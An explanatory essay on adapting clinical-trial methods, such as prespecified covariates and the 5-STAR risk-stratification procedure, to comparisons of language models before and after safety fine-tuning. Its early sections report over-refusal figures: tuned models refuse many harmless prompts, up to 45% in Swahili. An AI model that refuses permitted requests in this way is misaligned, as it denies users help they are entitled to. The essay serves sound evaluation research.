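# Choosing Covariates and Risk Strata Before Unblinding When Comparing AI Safety Fine-Tunes

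## Safety fine-tunes, mixed prompts and subgroups chosen after the results

A safety fine-tune is further training meant to make a language model respond more safely. Developers usually train on harmful requests paired with refusals, together with harmless requests paired with helpful answers. To find out whether the training worked, evaluators compare the model before and after it on a large, mixed set of prompts. The version before is the base model and the version after is the tuned model. (Elsewhere "base model" often means a model fresh from its first training on raw text. In a before-and-after comparison it means whatever version the safety fine-tune started from.)

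An evaluator who tests a safety fine-tune on a mixed set of prompts may want to know whether the training helped in Korean, or against requests disguised as fiction. The same results can be split to answer dozens of such questions, and some of the answers will look striking by chance alone. Clinical trialists have the same problem with patients. One of their defences is to list in advance the characteristics that predict the outcome, group patients by risk without seeing who received which treatment, and only then compare the treatments within the groups and combine the results. Whether this approach would help evaluators of safety fine-tunes depends on what they measure and on how subgroup claims go wrong.

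### How evaluators compare the two models

Both models answer the same prompts, and a judge, either a person or another model, scores each response. On a harmful prompt, the judge checks for harmful compliance, which means giving the harmful help requested. Many papers call the rate of harmful compliance the attack success rate. On a harmless prompt, the judge checks for over-refusal, which means refusing a prompt that the model should have answered. Evaluators need both measures because a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request.

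Both models answer every prompt, so each prompt acts as its own control. Suppose the base model complies with 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the tuned model with 100. Both models might comply with 80 of the prompts, only the base model with 120, and only the tuned model with 20. The fall of ten percentage points then comes entirely from the 140 discordant prompts, those on which exactly one model complied. Most clinical trials can't compare treatments within the same patient, because each patient gets only one.

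Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran a comparison of this kind in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and replaced the words that made each request harmful with a blank. They then translated the templates and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, so the harmful and harmless prompts share most of their wording. A judge model scored the answers.

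The scores depend partly on the judge. When two other models rescored a sample of 5,000 responses, their scores for harmful compliance agreed only moderately with the first judge's, mostly because the first judge was stricter. Harmful compliance still fell after the full training on all three judges' scores. Human raters accepted 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the measured over-refusal may be reasonable caution.

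### The effect depends on the kind of prompt

One of the models was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table gives its rates before and after the complete safety fine-tune, which first trained the model to imitate good answers and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Prompts | Harmful compliance, base → tuned | Over-refusal, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over languages | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
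| English | 1.3% → 0.3% | 10.3% → 10.1% |
| Korean | 38.6% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 36.2% |
| Swahili | 20.3% → 1.0% | 0.3% → 45.1% |
| Amharic | 5.8% → 23.1% | 0.6% → 0.0% |

An evaluator who tested only in English would have concluded that the training barely reduced harmful compliance and did not make the model refuse more harmless prompts. In Korean, the training removed most of the harmful compliance, but the tuned model also began to refuse more than a third of the harmless prompts.

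The Amharic result is harder to interpret. Of the 59 languages other than English, Amharic is the only one in which harmful compliance with the translated prompts rose. The same recipe lowered the Amharic rate in the two other models that Neuwinger and colleagues broke down by language, from 31.8% to 1.3% in Apertus-8B and from 15.3% to 3.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also flag the tuned Olmo model's average because at least one group of prompts behind it had fewer than 30 responses that the judge could score. If Amharic is one such group, 23.1% could mean three harmful answers out of thirteen. The rise may be real, but the worst of 59 results can look alarming by chance.

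Attack technique also matters. A jailbreak wrapper is text placed around a request to get a model to comply. Training cut Apertus-8B's harmful compliance from 10.3% to 1.4% on the multilingual prompts without wrappers, and from 31.8% to 0.2% on a separate set of wrapped prompts. The two sets differ in more than the wrapper, but the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

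The effect of a safety fine-tune can also vary with the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse with training that rewards safe and useful output. The second method made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, but left safety about the same on plainly benign and plainly malicious prompts. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts.

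These patterns do not always carry over from one pair of models to the next. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measures how often a judge finds an unaligned model's answer to a harmless but sensitive question more helpful than the aligned model's answer. Its main result is that speakers of other languages lose more helpfulness to safety training than English speakers do. Most of its comparisons used released models from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were safety data. In that pair, the judge preferred the unaligned model 57.9% of the time in English and 41.6% on average in four other languages, the reverse of the main result. This may be entirely because the safety data were all in English, but it still means that the main result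 holds for only some fine-tunes.

### Terms for describing prompts and errors

Take a Korean prompt that asks, inside a role-play story, how to break into a neighbour's flat.

| Term | Meaning | With the burglary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline covariate | A characteristic that a prompt has before either model answers it | Its language, or its use of role-play. The length of the response does not count |
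| Subgroup | The prompts that share some characteristic | All Korean prompts |
| Prognostic covariate | A baseline covariate that predicts the outcome whichever model answers | Role-play, if it makes both models likelier to comply |
| Effect modifier | A baseline covariate across which the effect of the fine-tune differs | Language, if the training helps more in Korean than in English |
| Stratum | One of a set of groups that do not overlap and together cover every prompt | The high-risk group, which also holds English and Thai prompts of similar risk |
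| Blinding | Keeping someone from knowing which model produced which response | The judge reads both answers without the models' names |
| Type I error | Declaring an effect when there is none | The models are equally likely to comply with this and every other prompt, and the evaluator announces an improvement in Korean |

The stratum in the table is a risk stratum, a group of prompts with a similar expected rate of harmful compliance. An analyst is label-blind if they see all the scores but do not know which model each score belongs to, and outcome-blind if they have seen no scores from the comparison. People often call label-blind analysts outcome-blind, but the two kinds of blinding offer different protection.

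Prognostic covariates and effect modifiers are easy to confuse, partly because a single covariate can be both. Whether it counts as a modifier can also depend on whether the effect is measured in relative or absolute terms. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, give the example of a treatment that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. High-risk patients go from 20% to 15% and the rest from 4% to 3%, so the absolute reduction is five percentage points in the first group and one in the second. If a fine-tune cut harmful compliance by a quarter on every type of prompt, role-play would modify its effect in percentage points but not its relative effect.

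A fine-tune can also change what a covariate predicts. The jailbreak wrappers were associated with a much higher compliance rate in the untrained Apertus model and a slightly lower one in the trained model. A wrapper therefore predicts compliance well only in the untrained model, so it doesn't meet the definition of a prognostic covariate.

### The arithmetic of choosing afterwards

Evaluators usually report a difference with its p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the fine-tune had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If there is no real effect, a single test at that threshold still gives a significant result 5% of the time, which is called a type I error.

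Now let an evaluator split the prompts into 20 subgroups and test each one. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid an error is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one significant result is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A fine-tune that does nothing will therefore produce at least one false finding in almost two evaluations out of three. About half of these findings will make the fine-tune look worse, but the chance of at least one that makes it look better is still 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Testing over-refusal in the same way on separate prompts brings the total to 40 tests and raises the chance of at least one significant result to 87%. With 59 languages and one outcome, that chance is 95%.

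Real subgroups are seldom independent. The Korean and Thai prompts may be translations of the same English requests, and a role-play subgroup includes prompts in every language. This dependence generally lowers the chance of at least one false finding, down to 5% in the extreme case where all the tests always agree. It does not change the expected number of false findings, which is still one for 20 tests.

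Testing 20 subgroups is harmless if the evaluator reports all 20 results, because readers can see that chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. Statisticians can also correct the threshold for the number of tests. The result is misleading when the evaluator reports one subgroup and leaves out the other 19, or tested them so informally that nobody counted.

### What medicine learned about subgroup claims

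The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attack in 17,187 patients. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 804 of 8,587 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 1,016 of 8,600 given a placebo. Aspirin cut the odds of death by 23%, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for patients born under Gemini or Libra, while it lowered them by 28% for everyone else.

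Peto (2011) explained in *Current misconception 3* that the researchers got this result by calculating the effect of aspirin in all 12 signs and combining the signs with the least promising results. Gemini and Libra together had 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without. Among Capricorns, aspirin seemed to halve mortality. According to an account quoted in Watson's *James “not the cancer cure guy” Watson writes* (2024), the joke was aimed at *The Lancet*'s request for subgroup results during peer review, which the Oxford team thought was bad science.

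The usual advice, to test for an interaction, would not have exposed the trick. An interaction test checks whether the effect differs between subgroups, rather than whether it is significant within one of them. The two published effects, 9% worse and 28% better, lie about three standard errors apart, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.002. Taken at face value, that is good evidence that star signs modify the effect of aspirin. But the p-value is wrong because it is calculated as if Gemini and Libra had been chosen beforehand, when the researchers had picked them for their results from the 66 possible pairs of signs.

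Subgroup analysis can also miss real effects, because each subgroup holds only part of the data and a real effect can easily fail to reach significance there. The ISIS-2 group warned against taking a nonsignificant subgroup result as proof that the treatment does not work in that subgroup, and took the overall result as the best guide to the treatment's effect in each star sign. Kent and colleagues add that dividing patients by one characteristic at a time can hide large differences, since a patient's risk depends on several characteristics.

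Subgroup claims in randomised trials often have weak support. The abstracts of 64 such trials made 117 claims of a subgroup difference, but only 46 of these (39%) were backed by a significant interaction test. Of those 46, the researchers had specified 13 in advance and had adjusted one for the number of tests. Later trials or meta-analyses tried to corroborate only five of the 46, and none found a significant subgroup effect. Five is a small number, and interaction tests often miss real differences, so the other 41 findings are not necessarily false. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, a review of 379 trials, similarly rates the credibility of most claims of differing effects as low or very low.

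Peto made a partial exception for a single subgroup analysis if the protocol names it in advance and states the direction of the expected difference. In ISIS-2, for example, the researchers predicted in advance that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, would work best when given early. It reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within four hours and by 16% in those treated after five to twelve. Peto also warned that protocols naming several subgroups in advance can still give answers that are wrong in important ways. Listing 20 subgroups beforehand stops an evaluator from adding more later, but still leaves 20 chances of error.

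### Selective reporting in AI evaluation

Complaints about selective reporting are common in AI. *GardenBench* (2026), for instance, cites earlier work for the view that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. Direct evidence is scarcer, and most of it concerns capabilities rather than safety.

The most useful measurement comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Their scores vary with the wording of the instruction. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested such models with many plausible instructions and found that most models' published scores were above the median of the scores they got across those instructions. The researchers call this "prompt hacking" and note that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development. The developer may also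 have trained the model to follow that instruction, which would explain part of the gap without prompt hacking.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) audits 27 papers in one narrow field. In at least seven of them, researchers settled some part of the design, training recipe, metric or threshold after an evaluation. In one, successive changes to the model's input raised the correlation with the correct video-quality ratings from 0.576 to 0.797. In three papers, researchers added comparison models after they had the results. The audit covers too few papers, from too narrow a field, to give a rate for AI research in general.

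Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. This is close to choosing a subgroup after seeing the results, with benchmarks in place of groups of prompts.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general ability separately from benchmarks whose scores leading laboratories publish and from benchmarks whose scores they do not. If developers published only flattering scores, the first estimate should be higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against large and widespread inflation at the level of whole benchmarks. It has little bearing on selective reporting within a benchmark, where an evaluator decides which languages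 or attack techniques to mention.

For safety evaluation, the evidence mainly shows how much room analysts have to make choices after seeing the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and listed 29 choices that an analyst could reasonably make in more than one way. Varying only nine of them produced 384 versions of the analysis. Scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras describes preregistration, a dated public record of the analysis plan, as "virtually non-existent" in the field. These findings don't show how often evaluators of safety fine-tunes choose their subgroups after seeing the results, which would be hard to count without dated plans. If evaluators report that a fine-tune worked best in Korean, readers usually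 can't tell how many other languages they checked first.

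## The five-step procedure used in clinical trials

*Survival Analysis Using a 5-Step Stratified Testing and Amalgamation Routine (5-STAR)* (Mehrotra and Marceau West, 2020) turns the idea of forming risk strata before unblinding into a full procedure. Mehrotra and Marceau West, two statisticians at the drug company Merck, designed it to make trials better at detecting real effects. It also protects against researchers picking subgroups, because the groups are formed before the analysts can see which patients did better on which treatment.

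### Why mixed prognoses weaken a test

5-STAR is for trials that measure how long each patient goes before an event such as death. The standard analysis is the logrank test, which compares the number of deaths in each treatment group with the number expected if the treatment made no difference, given how many patients in each group were still alive at the time of each death. The test works best when the hazard ratio stays constant over time. The hazard is the rate at which surviving patients die at a given moment, and the hazard ratio is that rate under the new treatment divided by the rate under the control.

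In a mixed group of patients, the hazard ratio can change over time even if the treatment works equally well for everyone. Suppose half the patients are at high risk, with an 86% chance of dying within a year on the control treatment, and the other half are at low risk, with an 18% chance. Each half has a constant death rate, and the new treatment cuts both rates by 30%. The hazard ratio for all patients together is 0.70 at the start of the trial and 0.92 after a year. It rises because the treatment has kept more high-risk patients alive, so they make up 22% of the survivors in the treated group but only 14% in the control group. These patients are still dying faster than the rest, so the treatment seems to wear off in the pooled data. The logrank test then has less power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect.

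Trialists often deal with this by choosing a few stratification factors when they design the trial and running the logrank test within the resulting groups. Mehrotra and Marceau West see two problems with this approach. First, the designers may choose a factor that does not predict survival, which splits the data without any benefit, or miss one that does. Second, the stratified logrank test combines the groups using weights that suit a treatment whose hazard ratio is the same in every group, and it loses power when the ratios differ.

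Other research supports the first worry. Researchers led by the SWOG Cancer Research Network simulated modestly sized mid-stage (phase 2) trials and found that stratifying the analysis by more than one or two factors can substantially reduce power, according to SWOG's *Stratification Can Reduce Statistical Power*. According to Zhang (2024), in *A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials*, if a trial has already balanced the treatment groups on a stratification factor, adjusting for that factor alone should add no precision. The gain comes from adjusting for all the important prognostic covariates.

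Evaluators who give the same prompts to two models gain less statistical power from adjusting for covariates, because each prompt already acts as its own control. They may still want to follow the steps in order.

### The five steps

| Step | What the analysts do | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Name the baseline covariates that might predict survival under either treatment | Medical knowledge and earlier studies |
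| 2. Filter | Drop the covariates that show no sign of predicting survival | Pooled survival times, without treatment labels |
| 3. Stratify | Divide the patients into risk strata | Pooled survival times, without treatment labels |
| 4. Compare | Unblind, and estimate the treatment effect in each stratum | Everything |
| 5. Combine | Average the effects and run one overall test | Everything |

Mehrotra and Marceau West recommend making the list in the first step inclusive, but would leave out covariates that doctors are unlikely to measure in routine practice because of cost or inconvenience. They assume that the list contains every covariate that defines the true risk groups. This matters because the later steps can only remove covariates.

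The analysts filter the covariates with an elastic net, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. The remaining covariates go into a conditional inference tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the patients on whichever covariate is most strongly associated with survival. A second run of the tree merges neighbouring groups with similar survival. Both algorithms use the pooled outcomes of all patients, but not their treatment assignments. Because the analysts don't know who received the new treatment, they cannot draw the strata boundaries to favour it.

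After unblinding, the analysts estimate a time ratio in each stratum. A time ratio of 1.25 means that patients are expected to survive 25% longer on the new treatment than on the control. Mehrotra and Marceau West prefer the time ratio to the hazard ratio because it is still easy to interpret when the hazard ratio changes over time. They also report the estimated probability that the new treatment lengthens survival in each stratum, and suggest flagging any stratum where this probability is below 20%, a threshold they call subjective.

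The last step estimates a single average effect, the estimand:

Δ = f₁Δ₁ + f₂Δ₂ + … + fₛΔₛ.

Here Δᵢ is the expected difference in the logarithm of survival time between the two treatments in stratum i, and fᵢ is the share of all patients in that stratum. The overall time ratio is e^Δ. The null hypothesis is that every Δᵢ is zero, which is stricter than an average effect of zero. If the test rejects it in favour of the new treatment, the analysts can conclude that the treatment prolongs survival in at least one stratum, but not that it does so in all of them.

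### A hypothetical trial of 600 patients

Mehrotra and Marceau West first apply the procedure to simulated data on 600 patients, each with an equal chance of receiving either treatment. They use one-tailed p-values, which count only differences in favour of the new treatment, and a threshold of 0.025.

The standard analysis finds no significant effect. The hazard ratio is 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.08), and the logrank test gives p = 0.105. Two alternatives people use when the hazard ratio may change over time also find no significant effect. The MaxCombo test, which takes the most favourable of four weighted logrank tests, gives p = 0.057. A comparison of restricted mean survival time, the average survival time up to a fixed limit, gives p = 0.182.

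The plan lists 50 covariates for 5-STAR. The filter keeps ten, and the tree uses three of those: the yes-or-no characteristics X1 and X2, and the continuous X26, which it cuts at 0.35. The tree first forms six groups, and the second run merges them into four. The slides for Mehrotra and Marceau West's webinar *Survival Analysis using a 5-STAR Approach in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2020) list the effect in each stratum.

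| Stratum | Patients | Time ratio (95% interval) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highest risk | X1 = 0 and X26 up to 0.35 | 1.25 (1.06–1.47) | 0.62 |
| 2 | X2 = 0, and either X1 = 0 with X26 above 0.35 or X1 = 1 with X26 up to 0.35 | 1.22 (1.05–1.43) | 0.59 |
| 3 | X1 = 0, X2 = 1 and X26 above 0.35 | 1.14 (0.89–1.47) | 0.71 |
| 4, lowest risk | X1 = 1, and either X2 = 1 or X26 above 0.35 | 1.05 (0.90–1.22) | 0.90 |

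The combined time ratio is 1.14, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.24 and a p-value of 0.001. The logrank analysis of the same patients and survival times gave a p-value of 0.105.

Only the first two intervals in the table exclude 1, but this does not establish that the treatment works only for high-risk patients. The difference between the highest and lowest strata has a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.13, so chance could well explain it. Mehrotra and Marceau West do not flag any stratum and conclude that the treatment is generally the better option across all four.

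The strata depend on the algorithms' settings as well as the data. The documentation for the software package, fiveSTAR, includes a simulated trial of the same size with 50 covariates, which produces three strata instead of four. By default, the package requires at least 50 patients per stratum and allows at most four groups in a tree. The paper gives 40 patients as an example of a minimum, and its first tree had six groups. The filter also splits the patients at random during tuning, so two runs can keep different covariates unless the analyst fixes the random seed. Someone who tried several settings after unblinding could keep the most favorable result, even if each run formed its strata without the labels. The plan must therefore fix the settings and seed along with the covariates.

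### Two real trials, reanalysed after the fact

Mehrotra and Marceau West then reanalysed two real trials that had already ended. The algorithms formed the strata without using the treatment labels, but the people who chose the covariates and settings could have known the results of each trial.

The first trial had 599 patients with a blood cancer. Its planned analysis, an unstratified logrank test, gave p = 0.035, above the threshold of 0.025. Mehrotra and Marceau West started from all 14 recorded covariates. The filter kept seven, and the tree formed five strata from four of these: a genetic marker, a broader grading of chromosome abnormalities, the outcome of earlier therapy and a standard prognostic score. The combined time ratio was 1.23 (interval 1.08 to 1.40), and p fell to 0.001.

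The risk strata may not explain all of the improvement over the logrank test. The hazard ratio in this trial clearly changed over time, and two alternatives that allow for this, MaxCombo (p = 0.004) and restricted mean survival time (p = 0.014), also gave significant results without any strata. When Mehrotra and Marceau West used hazard ratios within the same strata, p was 0.018. Much of the improvement may therefore come from no longer assuming a constant hazard ratio.

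The results by stratum showed that the benefit differed with patients' risk, which an overall test could not show. In the three highest-risk strata, which held about half the patients, the new treatment lengthened expected survival by an estimated 50% to 85%. The lowest-risk stratum, with 12% of the patients, showed no sign of benefit. The estimated probability that the treatment lengthened survival there was below 5%, and Mehrotra and Marceau West think a regulator could reasonably question approval for those patients.

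This result deserves more trust than the star-sign result in ISIS-2, because nobody chose the stratum for its treatment effect. But it is one of five results and comes from only about 70 patients. If a treatment had no effect on anyone, at least one of five strata would have a p-value below 5% in about 23% of trials. At the 20% threshold that Mehrotra and Marceau West use for flagging, that would happen in about 67% of trials, so a flag is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

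The second trial tested ezetimibe, a cholesterol-lowering drug, added to a statin in 18,144 patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. Mehrotra and Marceau West analyzed time to stroke, an exploratory endpoint. Over 95% of the patients had no recorded stroke. The trial's designers had defined eight strata in advance, but several turned out to have similar stroke risk. With those strata, the logrank test gave p = 0.026, just above the significance threshold.

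The reanalysis started with 45 covariates and kept 22. The tree formed four strata using age (cut at 67) and a history of cerebrovascular disease, atrial fibrillation or heart attack. These strata differed much more clearly in stroke risk than the original eight, and p fell to 0.010. The lowest-risk stratum, which held just over half the patients, had the largest estimated benefit, with a time ratio of 1.50. No stratum came close to the 20% flag.

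The drop from 0.026 to 0.010 matters less than it seems to, because the two p-values reflect fairly similar evidence on either side of the significance threshold. Restricted mean survival time gave 0.024 with no strata. In the webinar, Mehrotra and Marceau West reanalysed another real trial, which they didn't name, and reported a bigger change, from 0.134 with the stratified logrank test to 0.023 with 5-STAR. They chose all these examples to illustrate their method, and readers can't tell whether they also tried it on trials where it made no difference, so the examples can't show how often 5-STAR helps.

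### How it performed in simulations

Simulations can show how often a method succeeds, because the researchers know the true effect. Mehrotra and Marceau West simulated trials with 600 patients each, 50 covariates and four true risk strata of about equal size. Median survival on the control treatment ranged from 6.0 months in the highest-risk stratum to 13.2 months in the lowest. They ran 20,000 trials in each of four scenarios, and each trial ended after 330 deaths.

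In the first scenario, the treatment had no effect, and 5-STAR declared a benefit in 2.49% of the trials, almost exactly the intended type I error rate of 2.5%. The other three scenarios had the same average effect, a hazard ratio of 0.70, but differed in how the effect varied across the strata. The table shows how often each method detected the effect.

| Where the treatment works | Hazard ratios, highest to lowest risk | 5-STAR | Stratified logrank | Plain logrank | MaxCombo |
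|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all strata | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 84% | 77% | 71% | 67% |
| Best at high risk | 0.42, 0.70, 0.86, 0.95 | 93% | 90% | 82% | 83% |
| Best at low risk | 0.95, 0.86, 0.70, 0.42 | 67% | 48% | 50% | 54% |

By the usual approximation, a trial using the stratified logrank test would need about 20% more deaths to match 5-STAR's power in the first of these scenarios, 12% more in the second and nearly 60% more in the third.

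The first row also confirms that mixed prognoses can bias an estimate even when the treatment works equally well for everyone. In that scenario, the ordinary hazard ratio, calculated without strata, was on average 9% too high, or about 0.76 instead of 0.70. The time ratio from 5-STAR was off by only 0.3%.

Steps 2 and 3 usually found the right covariates but often kept irrelevant ones too. The filter kept nine or ten of the 50 covariates on average, and it kept each of the three truly prognostic ones in about 94% to 99% of trials. Depending on the scenario, the final strata used all three in 83% to 98% of trials, but they used those three and no others in only 48% to 64%.

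Mehrotra and Marceau West designed these scenarios, and the conditions suit their method. The patients fall into four distinct risk groups, and the list of covariates includes all those that define the groups. Survival times within each group follow one of the three distributions that 5-STAR fits. The stratified logrank test used flawed strata. One of its three factors was irrelevant, another had a slightly wrong cut-off, and a prognostic covariate was missing. Mehrotra and Marceau West wanted to imitate experts who identify only some of the right factors, which is realistic, but the comparison does not show how much 5-STAR would gain over strata that experts had chosen well.

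### Later tests and alternatives

Independent tests of 5-STAR are hard to find. For example, *Statistical Considerations for Evaluating Treatment Effect under Various Non-proportional Hazard Scenarios* (2024) compares the logrank test with MaxCombo, restricted mean survival time and two parametric models on oncology trial data, but does not list 5-STAR among its methods.

*Assessing Benefit in Patients With Heart Failure and Reduced Ejection Fraction* (O'Connor, Rathwell and colleagues, 2025), which Mehrotra co-authored, is the most substantial later application of 5-STAR. It reanalysed VICTORIA, a completed trial of the heart-failure drug vericiguat, using strata determined by five blood biomarkers. For cardiovascular death or hospitalisation for heart failure, the hazard ratio was 0.85 with 5-STAR and 0.90 in the original analysis. For cardiovascular death alone, 5-STAR gave a hazard ratio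 of 0.79 (interval 0.67 to 0.93), while the original analysis gave 0.93, which was not significant.

O'Connor and colleagues conclude that the drug was more effective than the original analysis had shown. But the two hazard ratios measure slightly different things. Even when both are correct, an average of the ratios within risk strata can be further from 1 than the ratio for all patients together. In the earlier example, the ratio was a constant 0.70 in each half but drifted to 0.92 in the mixture. This difference may account for some of the apparent gain.

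A later trial, VICTOR, gave the same drug, vericiguat, to patients whose heart failure had not recently worsened. According to the American College of Cardiology's *VICTOR AND VICTORIA* (2025), vericiguat did not reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular death and hospitalisation, though fewer patients taking it died of cardiovascular causes than patients taking placebo. The lower number of deaths fits the reanalysis, but VICTOR's patients were too different from those in the earlier trial for the result to test it.

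Other statisticians have developed ways to use prognostic covariates without dividing patients into new risk strata. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) adjusts the logrank test for a prognostic score, a single prediction of each patient's risk based on earlier data. For the same power, the adjusted test needs 1 − ρ² times as many events as the unadjusted one, where ρ measures how closely the score tracks the outcome. With ρ = 0.5, it needs 25% fewer events. Because the score comes from other patients' data, analysts can build it without seeing the current trial's outcomes, which 5-STAR does not allow. When the earlier data lack an important covariate, adding covariates from the current trial restores some of the lost power.

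*Data-Adaptive and Model-Robust Covariate Adjustment for Time-to-Event Outcomes in Stratified Randomized Trials* (2026) lets an algorithm select covariates and then adjusts for them directly. It estimates the difference in the probability of surviving to a fixed time, which is easier to explain than a hazard ratio. 5-STAR is attractive partly because it produces a short list of patient groups with an effect for each, which neither of these approaches does.

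In 2020, Mehrotra and Marceau West left two questions for future work. The first was whether analysts who look at a trial's results midway should keep the strata they formed then or form new ones at the end. The second was how to extend the procedure to outcomes other than survival times, such as categorical ones. Evaluators of safety fine-tunes need that extension because a judge usually records whether a model complied, not how long it took to comply.

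### What regulators ask for

E9, the 1998 guideline on drug trial statistics from the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), encourages trialists to identify in advance the covariates they expect to influence the main outcome. It strongly advises them to specify the main features of the analysis beforehand, including how they will account for those covariates.

*Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), builds on E9 with more detailed, nonbinding guidance. The FDA recommends that companies specify the detailed adjustment procedure "before any unblinding of comparative data". Its reviewers will give more weight to this planned analysis than to later ones with different models or covariates. The FDA also accepts an unadjusted primary analysis.

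The FDA recommends choosing the covariates that the company expects to be most strongly associated with the outcome. These covariates can come from the scientific literature or from an earlier trial, which can also supply a prognostic index. Covariates that turn out not to predict the outcome are allowed but may reduce precision. The FDA also notes that statisticians understand these methods best when there are few covariates relative to the number of patients, and it asks companies to discuss their plans with its reviewers if they want to use more.

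5-STAR can meet the rule about timing, because a company can fix the list of candidate covariates, the algorithms and their settings before unblinding. But the company can't fix in advance which covariates will survive the filter or where the strata will begin and end. The FDA wants companies to discuss proposals for this kind of data-adaptive covariate selection with the relevant reviewers. Its guidance also does not cover machine-learning methods of adjustment. Most statisticians would count the elastic net and the tree as machine learning, so the FDA has neither endorsed nor ruled out this way of forming strata.

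The guidance also deals with prognostic covariates and does not cover using covariates to find the patients who benefit most. The FDA considers differences in effect between subgroups potentially important to patients and doctors, but leaves them to supportive or exploratory analysis. A company that followed the guidance closely could still pick out a subgroup with favorable results afterwards, but it could not present those results as its planned primary analysis.

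E9 also warns about covariates measured after patients are assigned to treatments, because the treatments could have affected those measurements. A trialist can stratify by blood pressure measured the day before treatment, but not a month into it. The same reasoning rules out stratifying by the length of a model's response, because the fine-tuning could have affected it.

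## Which prompt characteristics can be fixed in advance

The value of a baseline covariate must be fixed before either model answers. An evaluator can test a candidate by asking whether someone with all the prompts but neither model's responses could fill in the covariate's value for every prompt. If so, the fine-tune cannot have changed that value, and each prompt falls into the same group for both models.

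| Characteristic | Valid? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category, such as weapons or fraud | Yes | Whoever assigns it reads only the prompt |
| Language | Yes | The language of the prompt, not of the response |
| Attack technique | Yes | The attack text is final; no attacker rewrites it after a refusal |
| Number of turns | Yes | The user's turns follow a script and do not simply continue until the model complies |
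| Prompt length | Yes | The model's own earlier replies do not count |
| Source dataset | Yes | Every prompt arrives with one |
| Apparent intent | Yes | Raters judge it from the prompt alone |
| Response length | No | Training can make answers shorter |
| Refusal wording | No | It exists only if the model refuses |
| Judge's confidence | No | It depends on the response |

Setting aside scores when the judge reports low confidence could leave a different set of prompts for each model, because the judge may be unsure about different prompts for each. The confidence ratings may also be uninformative. In *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), a judge model scored 12,000 responses and reported high confidence in every score, but in a sample of 1,200, about 6% of its scores disagreed with the labels two physicians had agreed on.

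TAF-MED also shows how easily a group of conversations can depend on the model's responses. It consists of 500 scripted conversations in which a user with a serious medical problem announces a plan to self-treat and asks for medication advice. Among other things, it measures how often a model that answers safely at first gives unsafe guidance later. Llama 4 Maverick answered safely at first in 219 conversations and Grok 4.3 in 418, so their later failure rates are calculated from different sets of conversations.

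Using such a group to compare a base model with a tuned model can reverse the result. Suppose the base model answers safely at first in 200 of 500 conversations and later fails in 40 of them, or 20%. The tuned model answers safely at first in the same 200 and in 200 harder ones, then fails in 30 of the easier conversations and 100 of the harder ones, or 32.5% of the 400. Its failure rate is higher even though it did better on both sets, since the base model failed at the first turn in all 200 harder conversations. Jamil and Schmitt note that a fixed safe first reply would better isolate how models respond to the follow-up questions. It would also give both models the same group of conversations.

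### Risk scores from earlier models

Two Korean prompts about fraud can carry very different risks. An evaluator can often tell which is riskier from how earlier models answered them. The simplest risk score is the share of earlier models that complied with the prompt. It is analogous to the prognostic index that the FDA lets companies build from previous trials. The score must exclude the base model, since strata built from that model's own failures can bias the comparison.

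Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated more detailed scores from the answers of up to 192 models to about 5,000 prompts in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of the students from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the probability that a model answers a prompt safely is

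P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability to answer safely, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model with θ = b answers safely half the time.

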